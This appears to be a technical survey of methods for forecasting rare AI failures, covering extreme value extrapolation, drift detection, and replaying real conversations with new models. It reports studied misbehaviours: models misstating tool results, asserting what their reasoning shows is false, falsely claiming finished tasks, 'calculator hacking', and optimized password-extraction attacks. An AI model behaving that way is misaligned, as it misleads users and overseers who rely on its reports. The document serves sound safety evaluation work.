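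Even with identical input distributions, the line can miss. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the forecast error, measured on the scale of the scores, into parts:

forecast − actual highest score = rank noise + curvature − missing input types + remainder

The rank noise arises because the evaluator doesn't know how rare each test input is. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,000 event, but the 90% range for that input's true rarity runs from 1 in 330 to 1 in 19,500. Misplacing the ten points tilts the line, and the effect of the tilt grows the further the line is extended.

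Schwarzer and Niekum show that the rank noise has the same distribution for every model after adjusting for how steeply each model's scores rise. With the usual way of assigning survival probabilities, the noise also raises the forecast on average. In the example, the true line gives a score of −0.5 at 1 in 100,000, which corresponds to a probability of 19%. The average forecast from many evaluation sets of 1,000 would be about −0.04, or 35%. The bias grows with the ratio of deployment size to test size, which may explain why Jones and colleagues found larger overestimates in their longer forecasts.

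Assigning slightly different survival probabilities to the ten scores can remove this bias, but most of the noise remains. For one of their test settings, Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that no forecast of this general kind using the same ten scores could reduce the mean squared noise by more than about half. Fitting the line to more scores reduces the noise further, but the extra scores come from more ordinary inputs, where the line may not hold.

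Curvature is the error from a tail that isn't straight. The forecast is too high if the scores rise more slowly than the line as inputs get rarer, and too low if they rise faster. A larger evaluation set reduces this error relative to the rank noise for some tails, such as the normal and log-normal, but the error remains a problem at every size for a heavy Pareto tail.

### Kinds of input missing from the evaluation set

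A third source of error, which is harder to detect, is a rare type of input that the evaluation set misses. Suppose 0.1% of requests use an unusual format, and each has a 60% chance of getting a harmful answer. A deployment of 100,000 inputs would contain about 100 of these requests, which would produce about 60 harmful responses. An evaluation set of 1,000 inputs would have a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of containing none. If it contained none, the evaluator could still see the same scores as in the earlier example, forecast a worst-query risk of 19% and expect about five harmful responses.

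If a kind of input makes up a share ε of the traffic, the chance that it is absent from m test inputs but present among n deployment inputs is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n]

The table gives the results for 1,000 test inputs and 100,000 deployment inputs.

| Share of traffic | Expected number in deployment | Chance of absence from the test set | Chance of absence from the test set but presence in deployment |
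| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 99% | 63% |

One example of a rare kind of input isn't enough for a good forecast. If it scores much higher than the other nine scores used to fit the line, it pulls the line away from them without showing how risk varies among inputs of its kind. For a kind with a 0.1% share, the evaluator would need 10,000 random inputs to expect ten examples. Testing that kind separately takes far fewer inputs, but only works if the evaluator knows it exists. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a framework that estimates the probability of a behaviour and describes the regions of possible prompts where it is most severe. Such a search might find kinds of input that a random sample misses.

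Adjusting the forecast afterwards can't solve the problem in general. When the evaluation set contains only common inputs, the forecast depends only on their scores, so it is the same whether or not the deployment contains a dangerous rare kind of input. A safety margin based on past errors would cover the average error but not the deployments where the error is unusually large.

Schwarzer and Niekum also found underprediction on real prompts. They took prompts that WildChat marks as toxic and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested, which came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example with Qwen3-0.6B, which they chose for its large error, a line based on 250 prompts gave a probability about 60 times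 too low for the worst of 2,050 other prompts.

These results look worse than those of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were too low only a third of the time. Their forecasts may have done better because they generated all the queries for each question by giving the same model the same instruction, so rare kinds of query may have been less of a problem than in real traffic. A tail that curves upwards could also explain the underprediction. The eleven results aren't independent, since they all use the same collection of prompts. An offensive first word is also a mild failure compared with those a developer would most want to forecast.

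Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that, in a large enough deployment, two input distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases. Even slight drift could therefore make the forecast badly wrong.

### Training a model to have predictable failures

A better forecasting formula won't help if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model so that its highest scores fall closer to the line. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small fit set and a large deployment set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the fit set, then adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast's squared error.

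A model could also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run that had no safeguard and used the same split at every step, the squared forecast error on new inputs fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any part of an adjustment that would raise an input's risk score. It also penalizes changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

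The first test was a game in which Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret. The risk score came from the probability that the first word of the reply would be the password. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks the researchers had optimized against the model, so a set of 44 prompts used to fit the forecast usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords the model had not seen in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the typical error fell about eightfold. Training the model simply to leak less, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six.

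The second test used a small agent that had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding traps. Only about 0.15% of the layouts contained traps. The method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for better performance, which reduced it by a factor of 15. After a simple correction to each agent's forecasts, the factors were 52 and 26, respectively. The agent's average performance and its worst result on new layouts also improved.

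Training lowered the highest leak probability in the password game by about 40 orders of magnitude, but part of the large gain may come from training squeezing the scores closer together, which reduces the forecast error without making the tail any straighter. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this on a harder version of the game, where the main method reduced the squared error by a factor of 185. When they rescaled the scores to undo the squeezing, the forecasts were worse than before training. By that measure, training had not made the tail fit the line better, though a developer still benefits from the lower risk and smaller error.

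A gentler version limits both the fall in the scores and the squeezing. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts. After rescaling, almost all of the gain remained on WildChat and most of it remained in the game. Forecasts improved for 33 of 40 sets of WildChat prompts held out of training. These gains are modest, but the models still answered ordinary questions normally, whereas earlier attempts with the main method on WildChat had ruined the models' replies.

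Any training against a risk score can teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer. The password score covered only the first word of the reply, so a model might have learned to leak the password later. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained version never leaked it.

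Schwarzer and Niekum also tested a mismatch between the fit set and the deployment set, drawing the fit set only from the mildest family of prompts and the deployment set from the others. This raised the original model's squared error from 3.1 to 13.8. Training with the same mismatch reduced the error by a factor of about 59, nearly the same factor as without the mismatch, but this training required samples of the deployment prompts.

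The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters, and most of the inputs were synthetic. The method also requires enough scored inputs during training to imitate a full deployment, so it is most useful to a developer who will later make many forecasts from small evaluation sets. All the new inputs in the tests belonged to kinds already present in training, so the experiments give no evidence about kinds that first appear after release.

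## Finding out whether the inputs, the traffic volume or the system has changed

Suppose a developer counts 20 severe failures in one month and 327 in a later month of the same year. The service may have become busier, people may be using it for riskier work, or the model may have changed. The forecast for next year depends on which of these happened, and the developer can't tell that from the failure counts alone.

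### Splitting the failure rate by kind of input

If each kind of input makes up a share w of the traffic and fails at a rate r, the overall failure rate is the sum over all kinds:

overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

The expected number of failures in a period is this rate multiplied by the exposure.

Suppose a model fails on 1 in 100,000 chat inputs and 100 in 100,000 agentic inputs. When agentic work is 1% of the traffic and chat is the rest, the overall rate is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100, or about 2.0 failures per 100,000 inputs. When agentic work is 10%, the rate is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 100, or 10.9. The average risk per input is more than five times higher, although the model is the same. If traffic also grows from 1 million inputs a month to 3 million, monthly failures rise from about 20 to 327.

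When the failure rates change as well, the change in the overall rate has two parts:

change = Σ (new share − old share) × old rate + Σ new share × (new rate − old rate)

Suppose the agentic share rises to 10% and an update then halves the agentic failure rate to 50 per 100,000. The larger agentic share adds 8.9 failures per 100,000 inputs and the update removes 5.0, so the overall rate nearly triples, from 2.0 to 5.9, even though the update made the model safer.

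The split depends on the order of the two changes. If the update had come first, when agentic work was only 1% of the traffic, it would have removed 0.5 per 100,000, and the shift in mix would then have added 4.4. The total is the same, but the reduction attributed to the update is only a tenth as large. An analyst should therefore choose the order before looking at the results.

The split can also mislead when a category is too broad. If "agentic work" includes both renaming files and administering servers, a shift from the first to the second raises the agentic failure rate and looks as if the model has got worse.

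### Checking the system with fixed inputs

To find out whether the system has changed, a developer can keep a set of requests and run it again after every update. *RADE* (2026), a framework for making language model systems safer, proposes measuring the share of requests for which two consecutive versions produce a different type of outcome, such as an answer, a refusal or a handoff to a person. This statistic misses changes in the content of answers, so *RADE* recommends scoring the answers too.

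Randomness can also inflate the disagreement rate. If a model refuses a borderline request half the time, two runs of the same version will differ on that request half the time, so the developer needs to run the old version twice on the same inputs to measure how much disagreement comes from randomness alone.

A small set of requests can reveal only changes in common behaviour. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) used 25 prompts to compare seven Claude models in an exploratory trial. Even if a system passed all 25, its failure rate on similar prompts could be as high as 11%.

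Companies that build on another firm's model may not know when it changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) presents a method for detecting such changes, which tests whether the probabilities a model assigns to the first token of its reply have shifted by more than chance would explain. The method could detect a single step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of other methods. The researchers used it to monitor hundreds of commercial API endpoints and found dozens of unexplained shifts. Such a shift is a good reason to repeat the safety tests, though it doesn't mean that the model has become more dangerous.

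### Changes in measurement that look like drift

A new judge can change the recorded failure rate even when the real rate is constant. If it wrongly flags nine more responses per 100,000 than the old judge did, a recorded rate of 2.0 per 100,000 rises to about 11. The growth in agentic work caused almost the same increase in the first example.

Developers often change their measurements. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI merged its hate and harassment tests and renamed its violence category. It had also changed its forecasting process so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns readers not to compare its scores directly with those in older cards, because policies, judges and datasets change. Nineteen days after publishing that card, OpenAI revised some health scores because it had set up the tests incorrectly.

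Clerical errors can look like drift too. Williams and colleagues originally recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies, when the correct figure was 267.7. GPT-5.4's rate was 322.3, so the mistake would have made a 20% rise look like a more than fourfold increase.

A change in logging can alter the recorded mix of inputs. Williams and colleagues left out conversations with file attachments and all traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If a developer with similar exclusions started logging its coding agent's traffic, the recorded share of agentic use would jump even if users' behavior stayed the same.

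A new system prompt can change how the system itself behaves. But the model's name stays the same, so an analyst could easily attribute the change to users.

Most of these problems are easy to check if the developer has kept the data. The old and new judges can score the same stored responses, both logging systems can run side by side for a week, and the model can answer the same requests under both system prompts. The analyst can use a dated record of every change to decide where to look.

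### Tests for input drift

If the measurements are consistent, the developer can compare a sample of older inputs with a recent one. The simplest method is to track the share of traffic in each category. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a paper on auditing the brands that language models recommend, industry monitoring tools have converged on two statistics. For continuous measures such as message length, they use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For categories, they use the population stability index:

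PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × log(new share / old share)

A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major shift. The growth in agentic work from 1% to 10% gives a PSI of 0.22, so this rule would not count it as a major shift, even though risk rises fivefold.

Someone has to define the categories and assign interactions to them. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Microsoft uses for office software with hundreds of millions of users. It labels each interaction along 21 dimensions, such as the user's intent, the subject and the length of the request. A language model assigns most of the labels, and only the labels leave the live system, which protects users' privacy. The researchers score how closely the share of interactions with each label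 in a test set matches the share in real traffic. A score of 1 means the shares are identical, and 0 means the match is no better than if the shares were shuffled at random.

A hand-made test set for Excel tasks scored only 0.284 when compared with a week of traffic from April 2026, while a synthetic set designed to match that traffic scored 0.917. The choice of test set also affected the quality ratings, with accuracy averaging 4.29 out of 5 on the hand-made set and 3.71 on the synthetic one. Not all of the mismatch was drift, because the hand-made set's creators chose examples to cover the product's functions and didn't try to match real traffic.

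The matching score is computed one dimension at a time, so it can miss a change in how features combine. If 10% of requests involve payments and 10% run without human approval, about 1% do both when the two features are unrelated. That overlap could rise to 10% without either share changing. In the Excel test, a synthetic set that ignored all relationships between dimensions still scored 0.897. Microsoft's system stores counts for pairs of labels, which could be used to detect this kind of change.

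Another approach avoids fixed categories by using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts have similar numbers. A widely used test on embeddings, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the similarity of pairs within each sample with the similarity of pairs across the two:

MMD² = average within old + average within new − 2 × average across

The result is close to zero if both samples come from the same distribution. To judge whether a larger value could be due to chance, the analyst randomly shuffles the old and new inputs together many times and recalculates the result each time.

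*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) discusses using this kind of test to detect people who send many queries to copy a model. Each query looks plausible on its own, so the researchers compare a whole window of traffic with normal traffic and set the alarm threshold so that false alarms are rare. In *ASK-NN*, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) use a simpler measure. They pool the two samples and calculate the share of reference texts whose nearest neighbour is also a reference text. With samples of equal size, this share is about half if nothing has changed and higher if the samples have separated. They tested the method on machine-written text and on false statements by language models, so its use on user traffic is an inference from those results.

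A developer can also train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it does clearly better than chance on inputs it hasn't seen before, the traffic has changed, and analysts can start by examining the inputs it classifies most confidently. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the traffic is unchanged, because the classifier may be poor. Levit and colleagues asked a language model to separate 100 human queries from 100 synthetic ones. Its accuracy was 54%, which could be chance, but rose to 65% when they told it what signs to look for.

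### Why these tests can miss a change in the tail

Most drift tests compare the samples as a whole, so they can miss a change in a tiny part of the traffic, even though severe failures may come from that part. Suppose a rare kind of request makes up 0.01% of traffic and fails one time in ten. It adds 1 failure per 100,000 inputs. If its share grows to 0.1%, it adds 10, so the overall failure rate rises about as much as in the agentic example. But the PSI is 0.002, a hundredth of its value in that example and far below any usual alarm level.

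A classifier's overall accuracy is no more sensitive. Even if the classifier recognized every one of these requests, its accuracy would rise only from 50% to about 50.05%. The developer would need around 5 million test inputs to distinguish that from chance.

Counting the rare requests directly takes far less data. A sample of 10,000 old inputs would contain about one of them, and a sample of 10,000 new inputs about ten. If the share hadn't changed, a split this lopsided towards the new sample would happen less than 1% of the time. The developer has to know what to count, though. For unknown kinds of request, the developer can count inputs with a risk score above a high threshold, which is also the starting point for formal tests of trends in extremes.

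Even a direct count can miss rare inputs if they are mislabelled. In Microsoft's system, the language model often labelled rarer emotions, such as curiosity and uncertainty, as neutral. It could also label a rare but dangerous type of request as a common one.

Drift tests also flag harmless changes. When a school term starts, the number of homework questions may double and trigger every test described here without changing the rate of severe failures.

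### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A drift test can show that the inputs have changed, but not how much the change affects the failure rate. A developer can measure the effect by running the same model on old and new inputs. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a method called Deployment Simulation, which allows this comparison and also forecasts how a new model will behave.

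OpenAI picks random user messages from recent conversations, deletes everything after each one and has the new model write the next reply. A judge model with fixed instructions checks these replies for each type of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. After release, the same judge checks the new model's real replies, so OpenAI can see how accurate the forecast was.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of the three earlier models. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence, and the rest mostly concerned dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

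The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It replaced them on April 20, after the release, having made the replay more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The team made its forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

### How accurate the replay forecasts were

Across the three model changes, the rate of a disallowed-content category rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, did so in 7 (54%).

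Three of the existing test's six misses were for extremism. It had recorded no extremist content from any of the models, so it could not predict the direction of change. Without those three cases, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the existing test in 7. Across all 27 changes in these categories, large and small, the replay was right 20 times and the existing test 16 times.

Forecasts of the rates themselves had a median error of 1.5-fold, but OpenAI says that the largest errors can be roughly ten times that.

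For GPT-5.4, the team also tried a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. The replay was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and a test of whether the replay was better gave p = 0.66. Many rates had hardly changed, which favours a forecast of no change.

The replay was more accurate than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These categories matter most for a release decision, but the comparison is a little unfair, because selecting them guarantees that the forecast of no change was wrong by at least that factor. A developer also finds out only afterwards which categories they are.

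The table shows three of the dishonesty categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In the first row, the method predicted a threefold rise almost exactly. Its worst error is in the last row, on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for the answer. The replay predicted that this would become rarer, but the true rate was 21 times the forecast. Assuming no change would have given a rate about three times too low.

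### Separating input shift from replay error

A replay forecast can be wrong because users' conversations have changed since the sample was collected, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues used three comparisons to distinguish between these causes.

| Comparison | What differs | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations, against GPT-5.4 in use | The replay environment | Replay error |
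| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 replayed on its own | The conversations | Input shift |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 in use | Both | Full forecast error |

The first two errors multiply to give the third, so they can cancel. If the replay environment halves a failure rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast looks accurate. A developer who checked only the full error would miss both problems, and the forecast could unexpectedly become wrong when one of them changed.

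Most of the error in the largest misses came from the replay. The older conversations alone would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold, so the replay environment must have accounted for a factor of at least eight in the forecast for calculator hacking. The team suspects the main cause was that the replay used different software from the live service to generate replies, and it has since corrected this.

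This is encouraging because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will do. But the result covers only a short period of drift, since the GPT-5.2 conversations came from December and January and the GPT-5.4 ones from two weeks in March. The older conversations also included earlier replies by GPT-5.2, so the comparison measures the effect of those replies along with any change in what users wrote.

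OpenAI later changed its approach for GPT-5.6 Sol, replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with both GPT-5.5 and the new model and comparing the results. This cancels out replay errors only if they affect both models equally. When OpenAI compared the GPT-5.5 replay with real use, the median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI treated a difference between the models as significant if it had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance, without correcting for the number of categories. With 20 categories, about two would pass that test even if nothing had changed.

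Agentic work is harder to replay because each step can depend on files, websites and other tools that have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. A judge model compared a real and a simulated continuation of a task and had to pick the real one. With the basic simulator, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

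In September 2026, OpenAI reported a similar replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company regards this mainly as evidence about risk inside OpenAI, because its employees and customers use the model differently.

### How much past data to use

A replay can only use past conversations, so the developer has to decide how far back to go. A long window covers more kinds of input and evens out seasonal patterns, while a short one better matches the traffic the new model will receive. Williams and colleagues used long windows but later concluded that recent data might have been better.

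They based this on their finding that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between adjacent deployments. This was true of the median variation, but above the 75th percentile the variation between deployments was larger, so the largest changes came with a change of model.

Besides OpenAI's adjustments to system prompts, chance probably added to the variation within deployments. The sample for GPT-5.1 had about 50,000 conversations a week, and self-harm failures occurred in 5.5 of every 100,000 replies. That is two or three failures a week, so one failure in one week and five in another would not be unusual.

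The best number of weeks to average depends on how rare the failure is. Suppose the developer samples 25,000 conversations a week, and a failure whose rate has been rising by 10% a week now occurs 10 times per 100,000. The latest week would contain only two or three failures, so an estimate from that week alone would have a typical error of about 63%. An eight-week average would be 27% below the current rate, but it would have so much less noise that its typical error would be only about 33%. For a failure 100 times as common, the latest week alone is better, with a typical error of about 6%, because the eight-week average would still be 27% too low.

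Recent data is better for estimating the rate of common failures, but older data may be worth using for rare ones, despite its bias. A developer can also measure the failure rate for each kind of input over a long window, then weight those rates by the latest week's traffic shares or by forecast shares. This works as long as the failure rate for each kind of input is stable.

### Replaying conversations that are two to three years old

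Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested the method with much older inputs. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which dates from April 2023 to May 2024, and had five recent OpenAI models write new final replies. They then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in real use.

The forecasts were more accurate than might be expected from inputs two to three years old. About 95% were within a factor of 11 of the true rate, and the true rates covered four orders of magnitude. On these inputs, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, although the behavior first appeared with that model.

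Recent data still gave more accurate predictions. Across three models, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.4-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent OpenAI conversations. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures can't isolate the effect of time, because the people who shared their conversations with WildChat also differ from ChatGPT users in general.

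Compared with the other categories, forecast errors were about 37 times larger in the six that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agentic work, including false claims about tools and unfinished tasks. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, given how many of the forecasts were within a factor of 11. Still, larger errors in these six categories are to be expected, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

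The true rates in this test came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agentic conversations than Codex. The errors could be larger for a coding agent, so a developer whose users are moving from chat to agentic work can't rely on old chat data to measure the added risk.

### The lowest rate a replay can measure

OpenAI says its replay can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In the WildChat test, one failure in the sample corresponded to a rate of 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, the true rate had to be about 3 in 100,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

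Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more examples than finding a known one, because nobody has told the judge what to look for. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would succeed if the sample contained at least ten examples. On that assumption, searching about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations could rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour that occur at rates above about 1 in 35,000.

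These limits are high for severe failures, since a service that handles 10 million messages a day would have 50 failures a day at a rate of 1 in 200,000. To measure rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the selection, much as importance sampling does for responses. They warn that even this would not be enough if a new model has abilities or tools that old conversations don't lead it to use.

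## Fitting extreme value models whose parameters change over time

A developer cannot measure the rarest failures by replaying old conversations, so they still have to extrapolate from near misses. If the inputs are drifting, the near misses may be getting closer to failure each month. An extreme value model can represent this if its parameters change over time. Hydrologists and climate scientists developed the methods below and tested them on rivers, rainfall, waves and temperatures, so applying them to AI risk scores relies on analogy.

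### Trends in location and scale

Suppose a developer records the highest risk score in each week's traffic. The usual starting point is a GEV distribution with

location in week t = a + bt

log of the scale in week t = c + dt

and a constant shape ξ. Five numbers then describe the distribution of the maximum in every week. The logarithm keeps the scale above zero however far the trend runs. It also makes d roughly the proportional growth per week, so d = 0.01 means about 1%.

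For example, suppose the shape is zero, the location starts at 10 and rises by 0.02 a week, and the scale starts at 1 and grows by 0.45% a week. After 50 weeks, the location is 11 and the scale is about 1.25. If a severe failure corresponds to a score of 20, its weekly probability rises from about 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 1,300.

Most of that increase comes from the scale. Far above the location, a GEV distribution with a shape of zero has an exponential tail:

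P(maximum > x) ≈ exp[−(x − location)/scale]

The table shows how much each change multiplies this probability, with distances measured in original scale units above the original location.

| Change | 5 units above | 10 units above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location rises by one original scale unit | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Scale rises by 25% | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| Both | 6.0 | 16 |

The rise in location reduces the distance by one at every level, which multiplies the probability by e, or 2.7. The rise in scale divides the distance by 1.25, so its effect grows with distance. It changes exp(−5) to exp(−4) and exp(−10) to exp(−8), and at 20 units it multiplies the probability by 55. With a heavier tail, both effects are smaller, but scale still matters more at large distances. If the shape is 0.2, for instance, the scale change doubles the probability at 10 units and the location change raises it by about 40%.

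The data contain little information about such distant levels. The highest of 50 weekly maxima is usually only four or five scale units above the location, where the two changes have similar effects. Even if the developer knew that the shape was zero, the estimated change in log scale over 50 weeks would have a standard error of about 0.38. The true change in the example is 0.22, so the developer could not distinguish it from no change, even though that change makes a severe failure seven times as likely. With 350 daily maxima over the same period, the standard error would fall to about 0.14.

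### Why the shape usually stays constant

The shape is even harder to estimate. *Fusing Sparse Observations and Dense Simulations for Spatial Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) fitted GEV distributions to coastal sea levels in the United States, and the median standard error of the shape was 0.21 at the tide gauges. An error half that size is serious at high levels, because at 10 scale units above the location, a shape of 0.1 gives an exceedance probability about 20 times higher than a shape of zero.

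Letting the shape parameter change over time means estimating a trend in a number that is itself uncertain. Shin, Shin and Park (2025), in *Building nonstationary extreme value model using L-moments*, call that typically unrealistic. *Non-stationarities in extreme hourly precipitation over the Piave Basin, northern Italy* (2025) tested a trend in the shape and found no convincing improvement. Its final model keeps the shape constant over time but lets it vary with distance from the coast, which substantially improved the predictions.

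A compromise like the one in the Italian model may also work for AI. If agentic tasks have a heavier tail than chat, a single shape parameter for all traffic will be wrong for both, and its best-fitting value will drift as the input mix changes. A developer with enough high scores from both agentic tasks and chat could instead fit a separate model to each, with its own constant shape parameter.

### Maximum likelihood

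The likelihood is the probability density that a model assigns to the observed data. If zₜ is the maximum in week t, define

yₜ = 1 + ξ(zₜ − μₜ)/σₜ

where μₜ and σₜ are that week's location and scale. The log-likelihood is then

−Σ [ log σₜ + (1 + 1/ξ) log yₜ + yₜ^(−1/ξ) ]

for any parameter values that make every yₜ positive. If the shape is zero, the terms after log σₜ become (zₜ − μₜ)/σₜ + exp[−(zₜ − μₜ)/σₜ]. The sum treats the maxima as independent once the model has accounted for the trend.

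The maximum likelihood estimates of a, b, c, d and ξ are the values that make this expression as large as possible. The expression evaluates each weekly maximum under that week's distribution. In the example, the weekly maximum had about a 2% chance of exceeding 14 in the first week and about a 9% chance in week 50, so a score of 14 is weaker evidence of a heavy tail if it comes late.

The method adapts easily to new variables, because each one only adds a term to the location or log scale. But when the record is short, a few large values near the end can produce a steep trend, which then dominates the forecast.

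### Bayesian fitting

A Bayesian analysis multiplies the likelihood by a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each parameter value was before the data arrived. The result is a distribution over sets of parameter values. Analysts usually draw thousands of sets from it and calculate the exceedance probability for each, so the forecast reflects the uncertainty in all five parameters.

When the record is short, the prior can also rule out implausible values of the shape parameter. *Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation* (2026) first tried maximum likelihood, but at about 6.7% of weather stations the estimated shape parameter was at least 0.5 in absolute value, which the researchers considered unstable or unrealistic. An informative prior substantially reduced the uncertainty, most of all at the stations with the shortest records.

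But some of that precision comes from the prior, so it is justified only if the prior is. *Estimating Causal Attribution of Anthropogenic Forcing on High-Temperature Extremes* (2026) uses a prior that limits the shape parameter to between −0.5 and 0.5 and puts about 94% of its weight below zero. Earlier studies justify this choice, because annual maximum temperatures often have a bounded tail. AI developers have no comparable set of past estimates. If they used this prior, they would be assuming that scores have an upper limit close to the worst already seen, so a wider prior centred near zero would be safer.

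A developer could also borrow information from related records. The study of American sea levels smooths its estimates between neighbouring sites because each record is short. For AI, the neighbours could be similar products or kinds of task, although it is less obvious which are close together.

### Fitting with L-moments

L-moments summarize a distribution using averages of ordered values. The first is the mean, the second is half the expected gap between the larger and smaller of two random draws, and the third measures asymmetry using three draws. Ordinary measures of spread and asymmetry square or cube each deviation, so one huge value can dominate them. L-moments don't use these powers, so they are more stable in small samples.

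They describe a single distribution, however, so an analyst can't apply them directly to data with a trend. Shin and colleagues solve this in two steps. They first estimate the trends in location and scale by a form of regression that gives little weight to outliers. They then use these estimates to transform each maximum:

z̃ₜ = (1/ξ) × log[1 + ξ(zₜ − μₜ)/σₜ]

If the parameters are right, the transformed values all follow the standard Gumbel distribution. The method holds the slopes b and d fixed and adjusts a, c and ξ until the first two L-moments of the transformed values, and the ratio of the third to the second, match the standard Gumbel values of 0.577, 0.693 and 0.170.

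They compared the methods on 1,000 simulated records of 50 values each, in which the location fell slowly and the scale grew by 2% a step. The table gives the root mean squared error in the 100-year return level at the end of the record. The last column shows an L-moment fit that ignored the trend. (The paper uses the opposite sign for the shape.)

| Shape | True level | Maximum likelihood | New L-moment method | No trend |
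| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35 | 79.5 | 186.9 | 35.9 | 38.7 |
| 0.15 | 44.0 | 27.6 | 17.2 | 19.5 |
| 0 | 28.6 | 15.4 | 10.8 | 11.8 |
| −0.25 | 15.2 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

Maximum likelihood usually worked well, but its estimates were far off in a few heavy-tailed records, which accounts for the 186.9. The new method avoided most of these failures. The model with no trend also had smaller errors than maximum likelihood in the first three rows, even though the trend was real.

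Ignoring the trend still isn't safe, because the model with no trend gave levels that were too low on average, by 10.5 when the shape was zero and by 30 when it was 0.35. In the heaviest-tailed case, the new method also gave levels that were too low, by 14, whereas maximum likelihood gave levels that were too high by 27. A developer who worries more about underestimating risk than overestimating it might rank the methods differently.

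The advantage of the new method also depends on the length of the record and the kind of trend. With 25 values, a shape parameter of 0.15 and a trend in location only, the errors were 6.7 for maximum likelihood, 6.4 for the new method and 5.3 for a model with no trend.

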